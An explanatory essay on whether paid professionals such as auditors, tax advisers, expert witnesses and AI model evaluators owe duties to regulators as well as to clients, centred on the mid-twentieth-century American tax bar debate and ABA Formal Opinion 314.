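# Duties of paid external evaluators to clients and public regulators

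## What does it mean to owe a duty to both a client and a public body?

Professionals often work for one party while another relies on what they say. A taxpayer pays an adviser, and the tax authority relies on the resulting return. A company pays the firm that checks its accounts, and AI companies now pay outside firms to test their models. The client hires and pays the professional. The public body is the arm of the state that relies on the work, such as a regulator, a tax authority or a court. Dual duty is the view that the professional owes a duty to both.

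People who argue about dual duty often mean different things by "duty". Some mean a contractual obligation, some mean a rule that professionals could lose their licence for breaking, and others mean something closer to a moral expectation. Distinguishing these meanings makes much of the disagreement easier to follow.

### The three-party arrangement

*Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers checks on things other than past financial accounts. It distinguishes the practitioner, who does the checking, from the responsible party, who answers for what the practitioner checks, and the intended users, whom the practitioner expects to use the report. Whoever hires the practitioner is the engaging party. Often the engaging party and the responsible party are the same organisation,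 which pays for a check on itself. According to *three party relationship*, a guidance page from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, users may do the hiring instead, and the practitioner has to show independence either way.

In tax, the client is a taxpayer who hires an adviser before filing. The United States uses self-assessment, in which taxpayers report their own position and the state checks only some of the reports. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits 1–2% of returns, according to a chapter in CALI's law-school textbook *Introducing Legal Ethics for Tax Lawyers*. It mostly accepts the rest as filed, including the adviser's judgements in them.

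A company's directors prepare its accounts, and the company pays an outside auditor to sign a conclusion about them. Shareholders are the main readers, but a securities regulator also relies on that conclusion.

Suppose a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable models, pays an outside firm to test whether a new model would help an attacker break into computer systems. The developer sends the firm's report to a regulator as evidence that it can safely release the model. The regulator may have no staff who could repeat the tests.

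Sometimes the professional does not know at the outset who will read the report, for instance because the client plans to publish it on its website. ICAEW tells practitioners to accept such work only if they can at least identify a typical user, since otherwise they may be unable to judge whether their criteria are suitable. An AI evaluator faces the same difficulty when it cannot tell whether a regulator or a prospective customer will read the results, because a test that would satisfy one could be useless to the other.

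### Why the fee does not settle it

Professionals do not always owe their duty to whoever pays them. Under lawyers' own rules, the duty is to the client, meaning the person the lawyer represents, even when someone else pays. Payment by an outsider "does not modify the lawyer's obligation to the client", according to the American Bar Association's *Law Firms And Associations*, a comment on its model rules. In *Ethics Opinion 1000*, the New York State Bar Association considered a case in which a client's sibling offered to fund an appeal that might damage the sibling's own interests. It concluded that the lawyer could take the money if, among other conditions, the sibling understood that the lawyer's obligations were solely to the client.

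In the New York case the payer comes second to another private person, whereas with expert witnesses in English civil courts the payer comes second to the state. Under rule 35.3 of the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay the expert. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) tests independence by asking whether the expert would express the same opinion if another party had given the same instructions.

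Who hires the professional still matters. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.3 Evaluation for Use by Third Persons* covers lawyers who assess a client's affairs for somebody else to read. The ordinary rules of loyalty and confidentiality protect the person under examination only if that person retained the lawyer. So the hiring relationship determines the professional's initial duties, and their role, a promise to the reader or a statute may add others. Whether the fee biases the professional's judgement is a separate question of incentives.

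### Kinds of duty and who can enforce them

A contract is the simplest source of duty. The professional promises the client certain work, and the client can sue for damages if the professional does not deliver it. A public body is usually not a party to the contract and normally cannot sue on it, unless the parties meant to give it that right. The contract can still matter a great deal to the public body, because in it the professional and client agree on the scope of the work, access to staff and information, and the form of reporting. If those terms keep a finding out of the report, a regulator may never see it.

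The duty of loyalty is the obligation to put the client's interests ahead of one's own and other people's. In American law it applies to agency, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The client enforces the duty and, according to the open textbook LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals*, may take any profit the agent made from the disloyalty and undo the transaction, as well as recover damages.

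The word "control" makes that definition hard to apply to auditors. A client can tell its negotiator what price to accept, but if it could tell its auditor what to conclude, the conclusion would be worth nothing to anyone else. An auditor can owe the client confidentiality and honest dealing, but the full loyalty that a negotiator or defence lawyer owes does not fit the job.

Reasonable care is the duty to do the work as competently as the profession expects. Because it comes from negligence law as well as contract, it can extend to people who never signed anything. CALI warns its student readers that non-clients sometimes sue lawyers. But an outside reader is not always owed this duty. Under the comment to the Minnesota rule, a legal duty to the reader "may or may not arise". Even where a public body has a claim, damages may be a poor remedy, because a regulator that clears a dangerous product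 on the strength of a careless report has seldom lost money itself.

A disciplinary body, by contrast, enforces professional rules, and the penalty affects the professional's standing. ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, has a Disciplinary Committee and an Appeal Committee, according to its rulebook. A bar authority can disbar a lawyer. Breaking a professional rule should not by itself give anyone a right to sue, according to the North Dakota Courts, though it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the proper standard. Following every rule may not be a sufficient defence to a malpractice claim.

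The code of ethics that ICAEW (2026) applies to its member accountants also refers to the profession's "public interest responsibility". Because the public interest is not a party that can file a claim, this responsibility has practical force only as far as the committees choose to act on it. Many AI evaluators belong to no such profession, so they have no licence that could be withdrawn.

A legislature, agency or court can also impose duties on evaluators directly. The public body usually enforces these itself, through fines, suspension or prosecution, and the client cannot waive them by contract. The IRS can discipline American tax lawyers under Treasury regulations, and their state bar may do so separately. Company law also imposes some public duties on auditors, and legislators have begun to write audit rules for AI.

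If an expert witness breaks an English court's rules, the judge may penalize the client who instructed the expert, either by ordering the client to pay costs or by barring the client from using the evidence. Clients therefore have a selfish reason to want an expert who takes the duty to the court seriously.

Tax lawyers also speak of a "duty to the system". Hatfield (2011), in *Ethics of Tax Lawyering*, concedes that its exact content is debatable, and the tax bar has long argued over whether it is a duty to the government. By the tests above it is only partly a duty, because no one can sue on the system's behalf, so it has legal force only where the Treasury or a bar association has turned it into a rule.

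### Not deceiving and volunteering

A professional may owe a public body a negative duty not to deceive it, or a positive duty to volunteer the relevant facts they found. The phrase "duty of candour" regularly causes confusion because it can mean either the weaker, negative duty or the stronger, positive one.

Almost everyone accepts the negative duty, even for professionals whose job is to take the client's side. Under the Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, that state's version of an American Bar Association model rule, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. But the lawyer "generally has no affirmative duty to inform an opposing party of relevant facts", and so can usually keep quiet when the other side makes a mistake.

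The boundary between the negative and positive duties is less clear than their definitions suggest. The comment to the Washington rule treats a partly true but misleading statement, or an omission that amounts to a false statement, as a misrepresentation. So a professional who says nothing may be safe, but one who writes a report must not mislead, including by omission. Suppose an AI evaluator runs ten tests, the model fails one, and the report describes only the nine passes and calls them "our testing". That breaches the negative duty. If the evaluator instead notices, outside the agreed scope, that the developer stores its model carelessly, and the report makes no claim about storage, the omission deceives nobody. Only a positive duty would require the evaluator to disclose the problem.

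Rules on written reports partly reconcile the two duties by requiring the writer to disclose the limits of the work. A Minnesota lawyer who evaluates a client's affairs for an outside reader should describe any material restriction, such as a source the client put off limits or people who would not cooperate. English experts must state the substance of their instructions, including oral ones. Neither rule requires the writer to hand over everything, but a reader who knows what the writer did not examine can ask about it.

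Most disputes concern the positive duty, since it burdens the client in a way the negative one does not. A client who expects its adviser to pass on bad news may stop confiding in the adviser. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Preamble* to its lawyers' rules argues that secrecy serves the public because people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to obey the law, when they know their communications will stay private. This argument is strongest where the professional's main role is to guide the client towards compliance, and weaker where the client hired the professional so that outsiders could rely on the answer.

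### Advocate, adviser, auditor, delegate

How much a public body can expect therefore depends on the job that the professional took on.

An advocate argues the client's side in a dispute, often against the public body, and may work against that body's interests within the law. Nobody expects the advocate to make the other side's case. But under the Nebraska text, a lawyer can be a zealous advocate and still assume that justice is being done "when an opposing party is well represented". A tax authority that looks at one or two returns in a hundred does not obviously meet that condition for the others.

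An adviser tells the client what the law requires or what would be wise. The advice is normally private, and the adviser signs nothing for outsiders. The IAASB therefore excludes tax consulting from its definition of assurance work, along with preparing tax returns on which the preparer expresses no conclusion. But the adviser still influences what the public body receives, so the tax adviser is the hardest of these cases to classify.

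An auditor checks conduct or statements against a set standard and signs a conclusion. Under the IAASB's definition, the purpose of that conclusion is to raise the confidence of users other than the responsible party. If the auditor cannot gather enough evidence for the promised level of assurance, and a qualified conclusion would be inadequate, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

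A delegate exercises inspection or certification powers on behalf of the state. For example, an engineer employed by an aircraft maker may certify a part for the aviation regulator. The engineer's signature legally replaces the regulator's decision rather than just informing it. The state therefore begins to look like a second principal, with its own claim to the engineer's loyalty, while the manufacturer still pays the engineer's salary.

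A person's duties change when their role changes. The English guidance on experts does not cover advice that a party gets from a specialist but does not intend to use in court, and such advice is likely to be confidential. If the party later asks the same specialist to give evidence, the specialist's overriding duty is to the court, even though the same party is paying. Holding two roles at once is harder. A Minnesota lawyer who is defending a client against fraud charges could not normally evaluate the same transaction for outsiders. ICAEW warns accountants who carry out a preliminary "readiness review" not to help design the client's controls, because they might later have to give assurance on their own work. An AI evaluator who helps a developer build its safeguards and then grades them is also assessing their own work.

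### Reporting up and reporting out

A professional who finds something wrong can report up, taking it to higher levels inside the client, such as its board. Reporting out means taking it to a public body or the public without the client's consent.

Under the Washington Courts' *RPC 1.13 Organization as Client*, a lawyer who knows that someone in the organisation is breaking the law in a way likely to cause it substantial injury must ordinarily report the matter to a higher authority within the organisation, if necessary the highest. The rule permits but does not require the lawyer to report it outside the organisation, and only if the highest authority has insisted on a clear violation of law or failed to deal with it, and the lawyer reasonably believes that substantial injury to the organisation is reasonably certain. Even then, the lawyer may reveal only what is necessary to prevent that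 injury. The permission does not apply if the organisation hired the lawyer to investigate the alleged violation or to defend against a claim about it. Jurisdictions differ, and the D.C. Bar notes that the District of Columbia's version does not widen the disclosures a lawyer may make.

Under the Washington rule, only injury to the client counts. The legal scholar Simon (2016), in *Duties to Organizational Clients*, accordingly describes reporting out as disclosure outside the organisation for the client's benefit. On that understanding, it is an act of loyalty that protects the organisation from the people currently running it. A lawyer who learns of a violation that endangers strangers but is unlikely to hurt the company cannot rely on this rule to justify disclosure, although separate exceptions to confidentiality may apply. Reporting out for the public's sake needs a different justification,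 and people usually have this second kind in mind when they ask whether an auditor or an AI evaluator should go to the regulator.

An expert witness in an English court who lacks necessary information, or whose instructions conflict with the duty to the court, may write to the judge and ask for directions. The expert normally raises the problem with the client first. Unless the court orders otherwise, the expert then sends a copy of the request to the client at least seven days before filing it, and to the other parties at least four days before. The client cannot veto the request, but it has at least a week to supply any missing information.

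## Does a tax adviser owe a duty to the government as well as to the client?

American tax lawyers argued over this question for two decades after the Second World War, at banquets and conferences and in law reviews. Hatfield (2012) collected what they wrote in *Legal Ethics and Federal Taxes, 1945-1965*. The writers were all men, and most were prominent. They included founders of large law firms, professors at Harvard, Yale and New York University, and Mortimer Caplin, who headed the IRS from 1961 to 1964. They had little formal guidance and hardly referred to the bar's own code of ethics, so they argued from their own views of what a tax system needed and what a lawyer was for.

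None of them thought an adviser could lie to the Treasury, the department that collects taxes, but they disagreed about whether the adviser owed it more than any lawyer owes an opponent.

### A mass tax that relied on taxpayers' own figures

The federal income tax began in 1913, but few Americans paid it until the Second World War. The number of individual taxpayers rose from 3.9 million in 1939 to 42.6 million in 1945, according to Hatfield, and by then almost 90% of the labour force filed returns. The income tax made up 16% of all American tax revenue, federal, state and local, in 1940 and more than 51% in 1950. The legal scholars Stanley Surrey and William Warren wrote that it had "changed its morning coat for overalls", as quoted in Thorndike and Mehrotra's history of the organised tax bar, *Who Speaks for Tax Equity and Tax Fairness?* (2018).

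No government office could calculate 42.6 million tax bills from scratch, so the mass tax depended on self-assessment, and people with complicated affairs relied on an adviser to do it. The law had also become harder to read. Erwin Griswold, the dean of Harvard Law School, recalled early days when the statute was under a hundred pages long and the income tax regulations filled one thin volume, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *13th Annual Erwin N. Griswold Lecture*.

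When tax rates were high, an adviser's opinion on a doubtful deduction could be worth a lot of money. The top rate stayed between 91% and 94% from 1945 to 1963, so a taxpayer in the top bracket who found another $1,000 to deduct saved more than $900. Thorndike and Mehrotra describe a boom in the 1950s, when tax specialists marketed one planning idea after another. They also cite the legal historian Steven Bank, who surveyed advertisements for tax planning and found that avoidance had become respectable, partly in reaction to the moralising defence of high rates during the Depression and the war.

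Both sides drew on the Cold War in their arguments. Merle Miller, who had started the federal tax practice at a leading Indianapolis firm, thought that the American government needed taxes to survive its contest with communism and that lawyers should teach their clients to respect the system. But lawyers who feared communism also feared a tax office that behaved like a police state. In the early 1950s, Congress investigated corruption in the tax bureau, and more than 200 current and former officials resigned, lost their posts or faced indictment. Lawyers therefore had some reason to hesitate before assuming that the bureau represented the public interest.

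### The Treasury bar

A lawyer also needed the Treasury's permission to represent clients before it. An 1884 statute allowed the Secretary of the Treasury to regulate people who represented claimants there, and in 1921 the department combined its instructions to them into Circular 230, according to the American accountants' institute's web page *Treasury Department Circular No. 230* (AICPA, 2025). Lawyers called the people the department admitted "the Treasury bar", though some of them were not lawyers. *Title 31 CFR 10*, the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that contains the circular as revised in August 1966, also covers certified public accountants and "enrolled agents", whom the Treasury itself licenses.

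The Treasury Department's *Relating to the laws and regulations governing the recognition of agents, attorneys* (1947), an earlier revision of the circular, defined practice as everything connected with presenting a client's interests to the department, including preparing and filing necessary documents and corresponding about them.

Thomas Tarleau, a partner in a New York firm, thought enrolled members of this bar owed the Treasury "open-handed dealing" on the facts. John Maguire, a Harvard professor, thought a bar committee could derive specific duties from the circular's general standards. Other lawyers thought the circular only applied the profession's ordinary ethics to tax work in more detail.

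Enrolment might support a duty in dealings with the Treasury, but the definition of practice makes it weaker support for a duty about what to advise. A lawyer who drafts a trust that stays in the client's safe has presented nothing to the Treasury, although a broad reading of "connected with" might cover papers the lawyer drafted with a tax return in mind. Much of the conduct that worried the writers, such as backdating documents or drawing up elaborate trusts, happened in the lawyer's office long before any official saw the case.

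It is also odd for one side of a dispute to license the other side's lawyer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an administrative law judge decides a case against a practitioner, and appeals go to the Secretary of the Treasury, whose department opposes the practitioner's clients. Boris Bittker, a Yale professor, thought this made it even more important for tax lawyers to stay independent. Lawyers owe special candour to the courts that admit them, but a court has no stake in who wins. Norris Darrell, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, found it "perplexing" whether a tax lawyer owed the Treasury more than a court or less.

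### The case for a dual duty

At the *Tax Law Review*'s 1952 banquet, which was about the ethical problems of tax practitioners, the New York University professor Jerome Hellerstein denied that citizens and their government are like plaintiff and defendant. He said citizens owe the government and their neighbours a share of the tax, even if people in business call them suckers for paying it. Because clients trust their lawyers, he thought lawyers should use that trust to raise the community's tax morality. He believed misconduct was widespread, and his examples were lawyers who backdated documents or recommended deductions that the law did not allow. Hatfield points out that these duties did not clearly go beyond those of any lawyer. Hellerstein went further only in asking lawyers to improve their clients' attitudes and to press for fuller disclosure.

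Merle Miller argued in 1961 that the government never pays any part of the bill. If one taxpayer pays less, the others have to make up the difference, so every tax case sets one taxpayer against all the others. He thought taxpayers also affect one another in less obvious ways. A revenue agent who has just dealt with a very stubborn taxpayer brings a different attitude to the next appointment, and most of the rules that taxpayers complain about exist because somebody "took a good thing too far".

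Miller's argument is a good reply to anyone who regards the Treasury as a rich opponent that can afford to lose, but it shows little about what lawyers owe. A pedestrian who sues a city over a broken pavement is also taking money from its other residents, and few people would say that the pedestrian's lawyer owes the city any special help. A defender of Miller would have to explain why tax is different. One plausible answer is that the government relies on taxpayers to report their own affairs, whereas a city can inspect the pavement itself.

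At a 1952 banquet, Tarleau agreed that most of a tax lawyer's ethical problems are the same as those of any lawyer with an adversary, and that no lawyer may use trickery or make false statements. But other lawyers may refuse to give facts to the other side, whereas Tarleau thought the Treasury was entitled to every pertinent fact because the taxpayer alone controls the facts in a tax case. He allowed for attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client, but argued that it does not cover the preparation of returns. He also thought that lawyers had to disclose material facts but could withhold "merely evidentiary" ones. For example, if a client deducts the cost of a business trip that was half holiday, the holiday is a material fact, but a hotel brochure in the client's desk may only be evidence of it.

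Tarleau added that lawyers who present facts carefully protect their reputation, which is their most valuable asset. Hatfield objects that if a lawyer volunteers a damaging fact about one client, the revenue agent will be more likely to believe that lawyer about the next client. The disclosure therefore harms the first client and benefits the others.

Maguire (1957) thought that tax lawyers had a "double responsibility", to the client and to the public interest, until a dispute reached court. After that, he thought they had few if any ethical problems that other trial lawyers did not have. He based the double responsibility on the tax system's need for a high degree of cooperation from taxpayers and their experts. Limiting it to the stages before court makes sense, because a judge hears both sides, while an official at an earlier stage may see only what the taxpayer has chosen to send in.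 Maguire never specified the additional duties, but he wanted a committee of the American Bar Association to give tax lawyers "marching orders" for commonplace situations.

Darrell thought tax advisers had "social responsibilities" to help make the self-assessing system work and to help improve it. He said they should explain to clients the policy behind the rules that affect them, because he thought that without willing taxpayers the government would have to turn to police-state methods. They should also speak out for better tax law, regardless of the effect on their clients. But he also held that a client who faces the Treasury as an adversary is entitled to the same devotion as a criminal defendant. He was sure of that, but did not expect a neat rule for everyday dealings with tax officials.

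Several of the writers asked whether an American lawyer would owe the same duty to a foreign government. The answer depends on which of their grounds for the duty is right. If the duty comes from patriotism, as Miller thought in 1952, the lawyer owes nothing abroad. If it comes from enrolment to practise before the Treasury, the lawyer owes it only to the Treasury. If it comes from the fact that taxpayers hold the information, as Tarleau argued, the lawyer owes it to any government that relies on self-assessment. That is a wider duty than Tarleau's remarks about the Treasury bar support.

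### The case against it

Mark Johnson, a New York tax lawyer, replied in 1963 that people have two relationships with the tax system. As citizens, they may trust the government and want it to have enough money. As individual taxpayers, they know that in a dispute either they will pay less or the government will get more. A person can consistently vote for a tax and then contest his own bill. The individual therefore wants an adviser who is "in his own corner", and Johnson thought that taxpayers who suspected their adviser of acting as a referee would stop listening.

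Johnson also credited the adversarial process between taxpayers' lawyers and the government's for a body of tax law that he thought remarkably coherent and fair. This is a reasonable defence of that process in contested cases, but it doesn't extend to a return that nobody examines, because no lawyer argues the government's side.

John Potts Barnes, a professor at Virginia, did not think that a lawyer should be "the keeper of the taxpayer's conscience". He believed that taxpayers of all political views carry on a "running battle" to reduce their tax. He thought a lawyer who shows them how to do so lawfully helps the system work properly, because taxpayers have as much right to the law's benefits as they have an obligation to bear its burdens. He still expected lawyers to act fairly and honestly and to advise clients to comply with the law.

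Bittker saw "a shadow of Big Brother" in the suggestion that lawyers owe the Treasury a special duty because it admits them to practice, or because it represents everyone and is therefore more virtuous than any one person. He thought citizens should be able to deal with their government at arm's length, even if that has drawbacks. He also thought tax lawyers already had enough guidance from the rules for all lawyers and from the law itself, which requires returns to be made under penalties of perjury.

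His objection counts against Miller's appeal to patriotism and any claim that the Treasury deserves loyalty because of what it is. It is weaker against Tarleau, who based his claim on who holds the facts. The legal scholar Regan's *Tax Advisors and Conflicted Citizens* (2014) describes the same tension without choosing a side. An adviser who treats the state as an adversary serves the client's private interest, possibly at the expense of the client's identity as a member of the public. But one who acts more like a trustee may settle every close question in the government's favour and leave the client with too little protection against it.

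Hatfield suggests that the two camps had different work in mind. Johnson and Barnes wrote about lawyers as advocates with an opponent, while Hellerstein and Miller were thinking about advisers working on a draft with a client and no opponent present. The sceptics were also defending the rest of the bar, since a specially high standard for tax lawyers would imply a lower one for other lawyers.

### Paul's change of mind and Mintz's three groups

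Randolph Paul, a founder of the law firm Paul, Weiss and an architect of the modern income tax, took both positions within about two years. According to Time's *Mr. Paul's Ideas*, when he joined the Treasury as a special assistant, he thought the main obstacle to an effective tax structure was taxpayers' insufficient "sense of debt to society". In the *Harvard Law Review* in 1950, he argued that a tax lawyer must not treat the government as a mere adversary, because a dispute with one's own government "puts the public interest into the equation".

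By 1952 he thought it "far from clear" that Circular 230 set a different standard from the one for lawyers in private litigation, and he mentioned in a footnote that he had changed his mind. He had worked through several concrete cases without reaching a definite answer, but he doubted that tax lawyers had any special responsibility. If they did, he was sure it ended when a civil tax case reached litigation. He still believed that tax lawyers should use their expertise to improve the law, even if their clients objected.

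Hatfield wonders whether professional rivalry influenced Paul. Lawyers and accountants were disputing who could do tax work, and if tax practice was simply the practice of law, accountants had a weaker claim to it. This is less convincing because most of the evidence Hatfield cites for the dispute dates from 1954 or later, but the two professions had issued a joint statement on the boundary in 1951, so Paul would have known about it. The simpler explanation is that he tried to apply the special duty to actual cases and found that it made little difference.

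Seymour Mintz, a Washington tax lawyer, described opinion within the tax bar at a panel discussion in 1963. A "sizeable segment" thought that tax lawyers had only the duties of other lawyers. A "larger group" thought that tax practice was special, because self-assessment could not work in a purely adversarial setting, because the state was not an ordinary opponent, because taxpayers controlled the facts, or because enrolment required more disclosure. Others, in between, thought that they never really had to decide, because low conflict and high disclosure were good business for the lawyer, the client and the government. These were Mintz's impressions, not survey results, but they suggest that Johnson and Bittker were in the minority.

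Mintz agreed with the lawyers who took a middle position. He called the question a "mere academic exercise" and advised his colleagues to act as if they had a dual responsibility. Crane Hauser, the chief counsel of the IRS, told the same panel that a lawyer's reputation with tax officials was worth "dollars and cents", and proposed adding a third responsibility, to oneself. Milton Young, another New York tax lawyer, thought the two responsibilities did not necessarily conflict, since a plan that makes the adviser uneasy often fails anyway.

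These remarks hold for a lawyer who meets the same officials every month. They hold much less for someone who sells a scheme to strangers and never meets an official, and many people in the 1950s market were selling schemes. Even a lawyer with a good reputation will sometimes find that candour costs the client money and brings no benefit in return. The lawyer then has to decide whom the duty favours on grounds other than good business.

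### Two predictions about honest taxpayers

Johnson and the supporters of a dual duty both wanted a tax system in which most people pay what they owe without the government forcing them to, but they made opposite predictions about how lawyers affect it.

Johnson's client-confidence argument runs as follows:

1. Taxpayers comply only if they have confidence in their adviser's advice.
2. They have that confidence only if they believe that the adviser's duty is to them alone.
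3. If the profession tells them that advisers also owe a duty to the government, they will stop believing it.
4. Taxpayers without an adviser they trust will fall back on tip sheets and their own protective instincts, and evasion will become widespread.
5. Widespread evasion would be bad for everyone.
6. So the profession should not recognise a special duty to the government.

The claim that widespread evasion would be bad is the only value judgement, and nobody in the debate disputed it. The four claims before it are empirical, but Johnson supported them by reasoning about what an individual taxpayer wants rather than with data.

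Remarks by Johnson's opponents offer a little evidence, and it is mixed. Darrell and Paul both warned that disappointed clients might move to more daring advisers, so clients clearly care whether an adviser is on their side. But those clients would still have an adviser, and Johnson's argument depends on clients giving up advisers altogether. Miller estimated that tax lawyers spent nine-tenths of their time stopping bad schemes, and they apparently still had plenty of clients.

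Confidence alone does not produce compliance, because clients can have complete confidence in an adviser who helps them hide income. Johnson's argument therefore depends on advisers steering their clients towards lawful conduct, as he and Barnes assumed they would.

The extent of the duty to the government also matters. Johnson thought that clients must get the benefit "of all doubts and of all choices". A duty to resolve doubtful points of law in the government's favour would deny them that benefit, whereas a duty not to withhold material facts would still let the adviser argue every legal doubt for the client. The second duty should therefore damage the client's confidence less, although it would certainly do some damage.

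No single writer set out the rival argument in full. It combines Maguire's claim about cooperation, Tarleau's about the facts and Darrell's about police methods:

1. The government relies on taxpayers' reports, and taxpayers and their advisers control the facts behind them.
2. The system therefore needs a high degree of cooperation from both.
3. If advisers treat the Treasury as an ordinary opponent, there will not be enough cooperation.
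4. The government will then have to police taxpayers much more harshly or go without tax that people owe.
5. Either result would be worse than some limit on advisers' loyalty to clients.
6. Professionals who practise within a public system owe it the cooperation that it needs.
7. So tax advisers owe a duty to the government as well as to their clients.

The first four claims are empirical. It is hard to deny that the tax system depends on taxpayers' reports, but how much cooperation it needs, and whether ordinary lawyering reduces that cooperation, are open questions. The fifth claim compares two harms, so it is partly a value judgement. The claim that professionals owe whatever cooperation the system needs is purely a value judgement, and it is the weakest step. A government may need something that nobody owes it. It needs revenue agents, for example, but nobody has a duty to become one.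 If the Treasury needs particular information, Congress can require taxpayers to provide it and punish those who don't. Advisers would then have to respect that rule as all lawyers must respect the law, and Bittker could accept this without accepting that advisers owe the government a special duty.

The central disagreement is factual. Johnson predicted that taxpayers would report less honestly if their advisers also owed a duty to the government, and his opponents predicted that they would report more honestly. Someone could in principle test this by comparing the returns of similar taxpayers whose advisers worked under different rules, but nobody in the debate had such a comparison. Later research started with more basic questions. In *Towards a general theory of tax practice*, Frecknall-Hughes and Kirchler reviewed the empirical studies of tax practitioners to determine what practitioners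 do.

### Did the two camps agree on actual cases?

Bittker thought the argument was academic. He observed that those who stressed the duty to the client still refused to take part in fraud, and that those who stressed the duty to the government did not think lawyers had to open their files to it. He expected people to agree about specific situations even if they disagreed about general principles.

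These writers agreed on much of the question. Johnson thought that avoiding fraudulent representations was a matter of a lawyer's dignity, and Hellerstein condemned backdating and unauthorised deductions. Both would turn away a client who wanted such things. Maguire, Tarleau, Darrell, Paul and Mintz agreed that a tax case in court was much like any other litigation, and Bittker, Johnson and Barnes saw no special duty to the government at any stage. Tarleau, who asked the most of advisers, still respected privilege and thought lawyers could withhold minor evidence.

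Suppose a revenue agent is examining a deduction and does not ask about the one fact that would defeat it, which the lawyer knows from preparing the return. In Tarleau's view, the lawyer has to disclose the fact because it is material and no privilege covers it. If tax lawyers have only the duties of other lawyers, as Bittker, Johnson and Barnes maintained, the lawyer may keep quiet as long as nothing already said to the agent is false or misleading. The client therefore pays more tax under Tarleau's rule. This situation is common, because officials rarely know as much about a deduction as the person who claimed it.

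They also disagreed about what to say to clients. A client can often reach the same economic result in two ways, one of which is taxed less. Paul thought lawyers should explain the choice fully and frankly, without bringing in their own ethical or policy views. Miller thought they should not hesitate to condemn a plan that offended their moral sense. Hatfield reconciles the two by suggesting that Paul was thinking of benefits the law clearly allows and Miller of doubtful ones. Miller's reasoning supports this, because he thought a plan that offended the lawyer would probably offend a judge too, and he cited cases in which courts had set aside statutory formalities to reach a fair result. That would make his advice a prediction about litigation, which Paul could have accepted. But Miller, Darrell and Hellerstein also wanted lawyers to teach their clients to respect the tax system, which Barnes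 did not consider part of the job.

Almost everyone endorsed a duty to improve tax law. Johnson asked for "disinterested public service" in bar associations and told lawyers not to argue their clients' cases there. But this agreement had little effect on what lawyers did. According to Thorndike and Mehrotra, Griswold complained in 1950 that the American Bar Association's tax section had said nothing about planned handouts to a few favoured taxpayers. He thought tax lawyers should sell clients their services "but not their souls". In 1961 Surrey, by then the Treasury's assistant secretary for tax policy, told the section that its members usually came to Congress to plead for clients. He conceded that loyalty to clients might prevent lawyers from saying what they think in public. If he was right, the duty to the client also restricts what lawyers do as citizens.

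The writers also disagreed about whether an adviser should point out doubtful items on a return, a question that the American Bar Association's ethics committee took up in its Formal Opinion 314 in 1965. They did not divide into the usual camps, since Maguire, who believed that advisers had a responsibility to both the client and the government, was as sceptical as Bittker about a general duty to disclose such items.

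## Is the state an adverse party to the taxpayer?

How much an adviser should tell the IRS about a doubtful item depends partly on whether the IRS is more like an opponent or a judge. A lawyer can usually let an opponent overlook a weak point, but must disclose more to a judge. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must tell the judge about a binding precedent that directly hurts the client if the other side has missed it. When the other side is absent, the lawyer must give the judge all the material facts, including those that hurt the client.

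The IRS resembles both a judge and an opponent, because its staff decide how much tax to demand and then collect it for the government, which is one of the parties. An adviser who knows of a precedent that hurts the client's case should mention it if the IRS is like a court, but can say nothing if the IRS is an adverse party, meaning an opponent whose interests the adviser may lawfully work against.

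### Opinion 314

A committee of the American Bar Association's Tax Section put the question to the association's ethics committee. Committees dominated the debate from then on, according to *Committee Opinions and Treasury Regulation* (Hatfield 2014). The ethics committee replied in April 1965 with Formal Opinion 314. In *Lowering the Bar*, a column first published in 2006, Ventry (2022) points out that the committee identified the IRS as an adverse party in its opening sentence. The committee also said that the IRS was not a tribunal, because it has no impartial judge before whom both sides can argue.

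A lawyer could therefore advise a client to claim a deduction that had a "reasonable basis", even if the lawyer expected a court to disallow it. Calvin Johnson (1986), a law professor at the University of Texas, quotes the committee as saying that a lawyer was under no duty to disclose weaknesses to the IRS on a return "any more than he would be to make such disclosures to a brother lawyer". Lawyers still could not deliberately mislead the IRS by misstatement, by silence or through the client.

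The committee had good grounds for saying that the IRS is not a court, but that does not make the IRS an opponent. A city official may refuse a building permit, and the applicant may even end up in court with the city, but few people would call the application the first step in a lawsuit.

### What is a tax return for?

Tax lawyers writing in the 1950s and early 1960s had already argued about whether to disclose doubtful items, and their answers depended on what they thought a tax return was for. According to Hatfield, Norris Darrell thought a lawyer should disclose any item the government would probably try to tax, whatever the lawyer thought of the merits, except where the courts had uniformly sided with taxpayers and the government "bullheadedly" had not given up. Jerome Hellerstein wanted "full and fair disclosure", although he thought most of the tax bar felt no duty to recommend it.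 Randolph Paul accepted silence where the law was a "thicket of obscurity", but he believed most tax lawyers would insist on drawing a revenue agent's attention to a substantially debatable item.

Boris Bittker treated the question most thoroughly. He saw two arguments for a general duty to disclose. The first is that the adviser may be wrong about the law, and disclosure lets the government and the taxpayer resolve the point in an orderly way. The second is that a taxpayer should not gain simply because the IRS receives too many returns to read.

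He weighed several practical objections against these. The Treasury's regulations already required taxpayers to disclose particular things, such as stock they received in supposedly tax-free reorganisations, but imposed no general duty to disclose. A general duty would bring the IRS "hundreds of thousands of riders" a year. It would logically have to cover omitted income as well as deductions, and the judgements behind each figure, such as how a manufacturer allocates its costs.

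Bittker thought the dispute reflected two conceptions of the tax return. On the "honest-belief" approach, taxpayers use it to state what they and their advisers honestly think they owe. On the "audit-assistance" approach, they use it to tell the government whatever it needs to choose which returns to examine. He conceded that full disclosure was a loftier vision of cooperation, but he preferred honest belief. He thought that if the IRS wanted more information, it should specify what it wanted and penalise people who withheld it.

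His most persuasive objection was that a vague duty encourages dishonesty. An adviser who must disclose "debatable" items has a reason to decide that nothing is debatable. Bittker called the effect on taxpayers "moral wear and tear". John Maguire suspected that this had already happened, and that lawyers praised open returns more often than they filed them.

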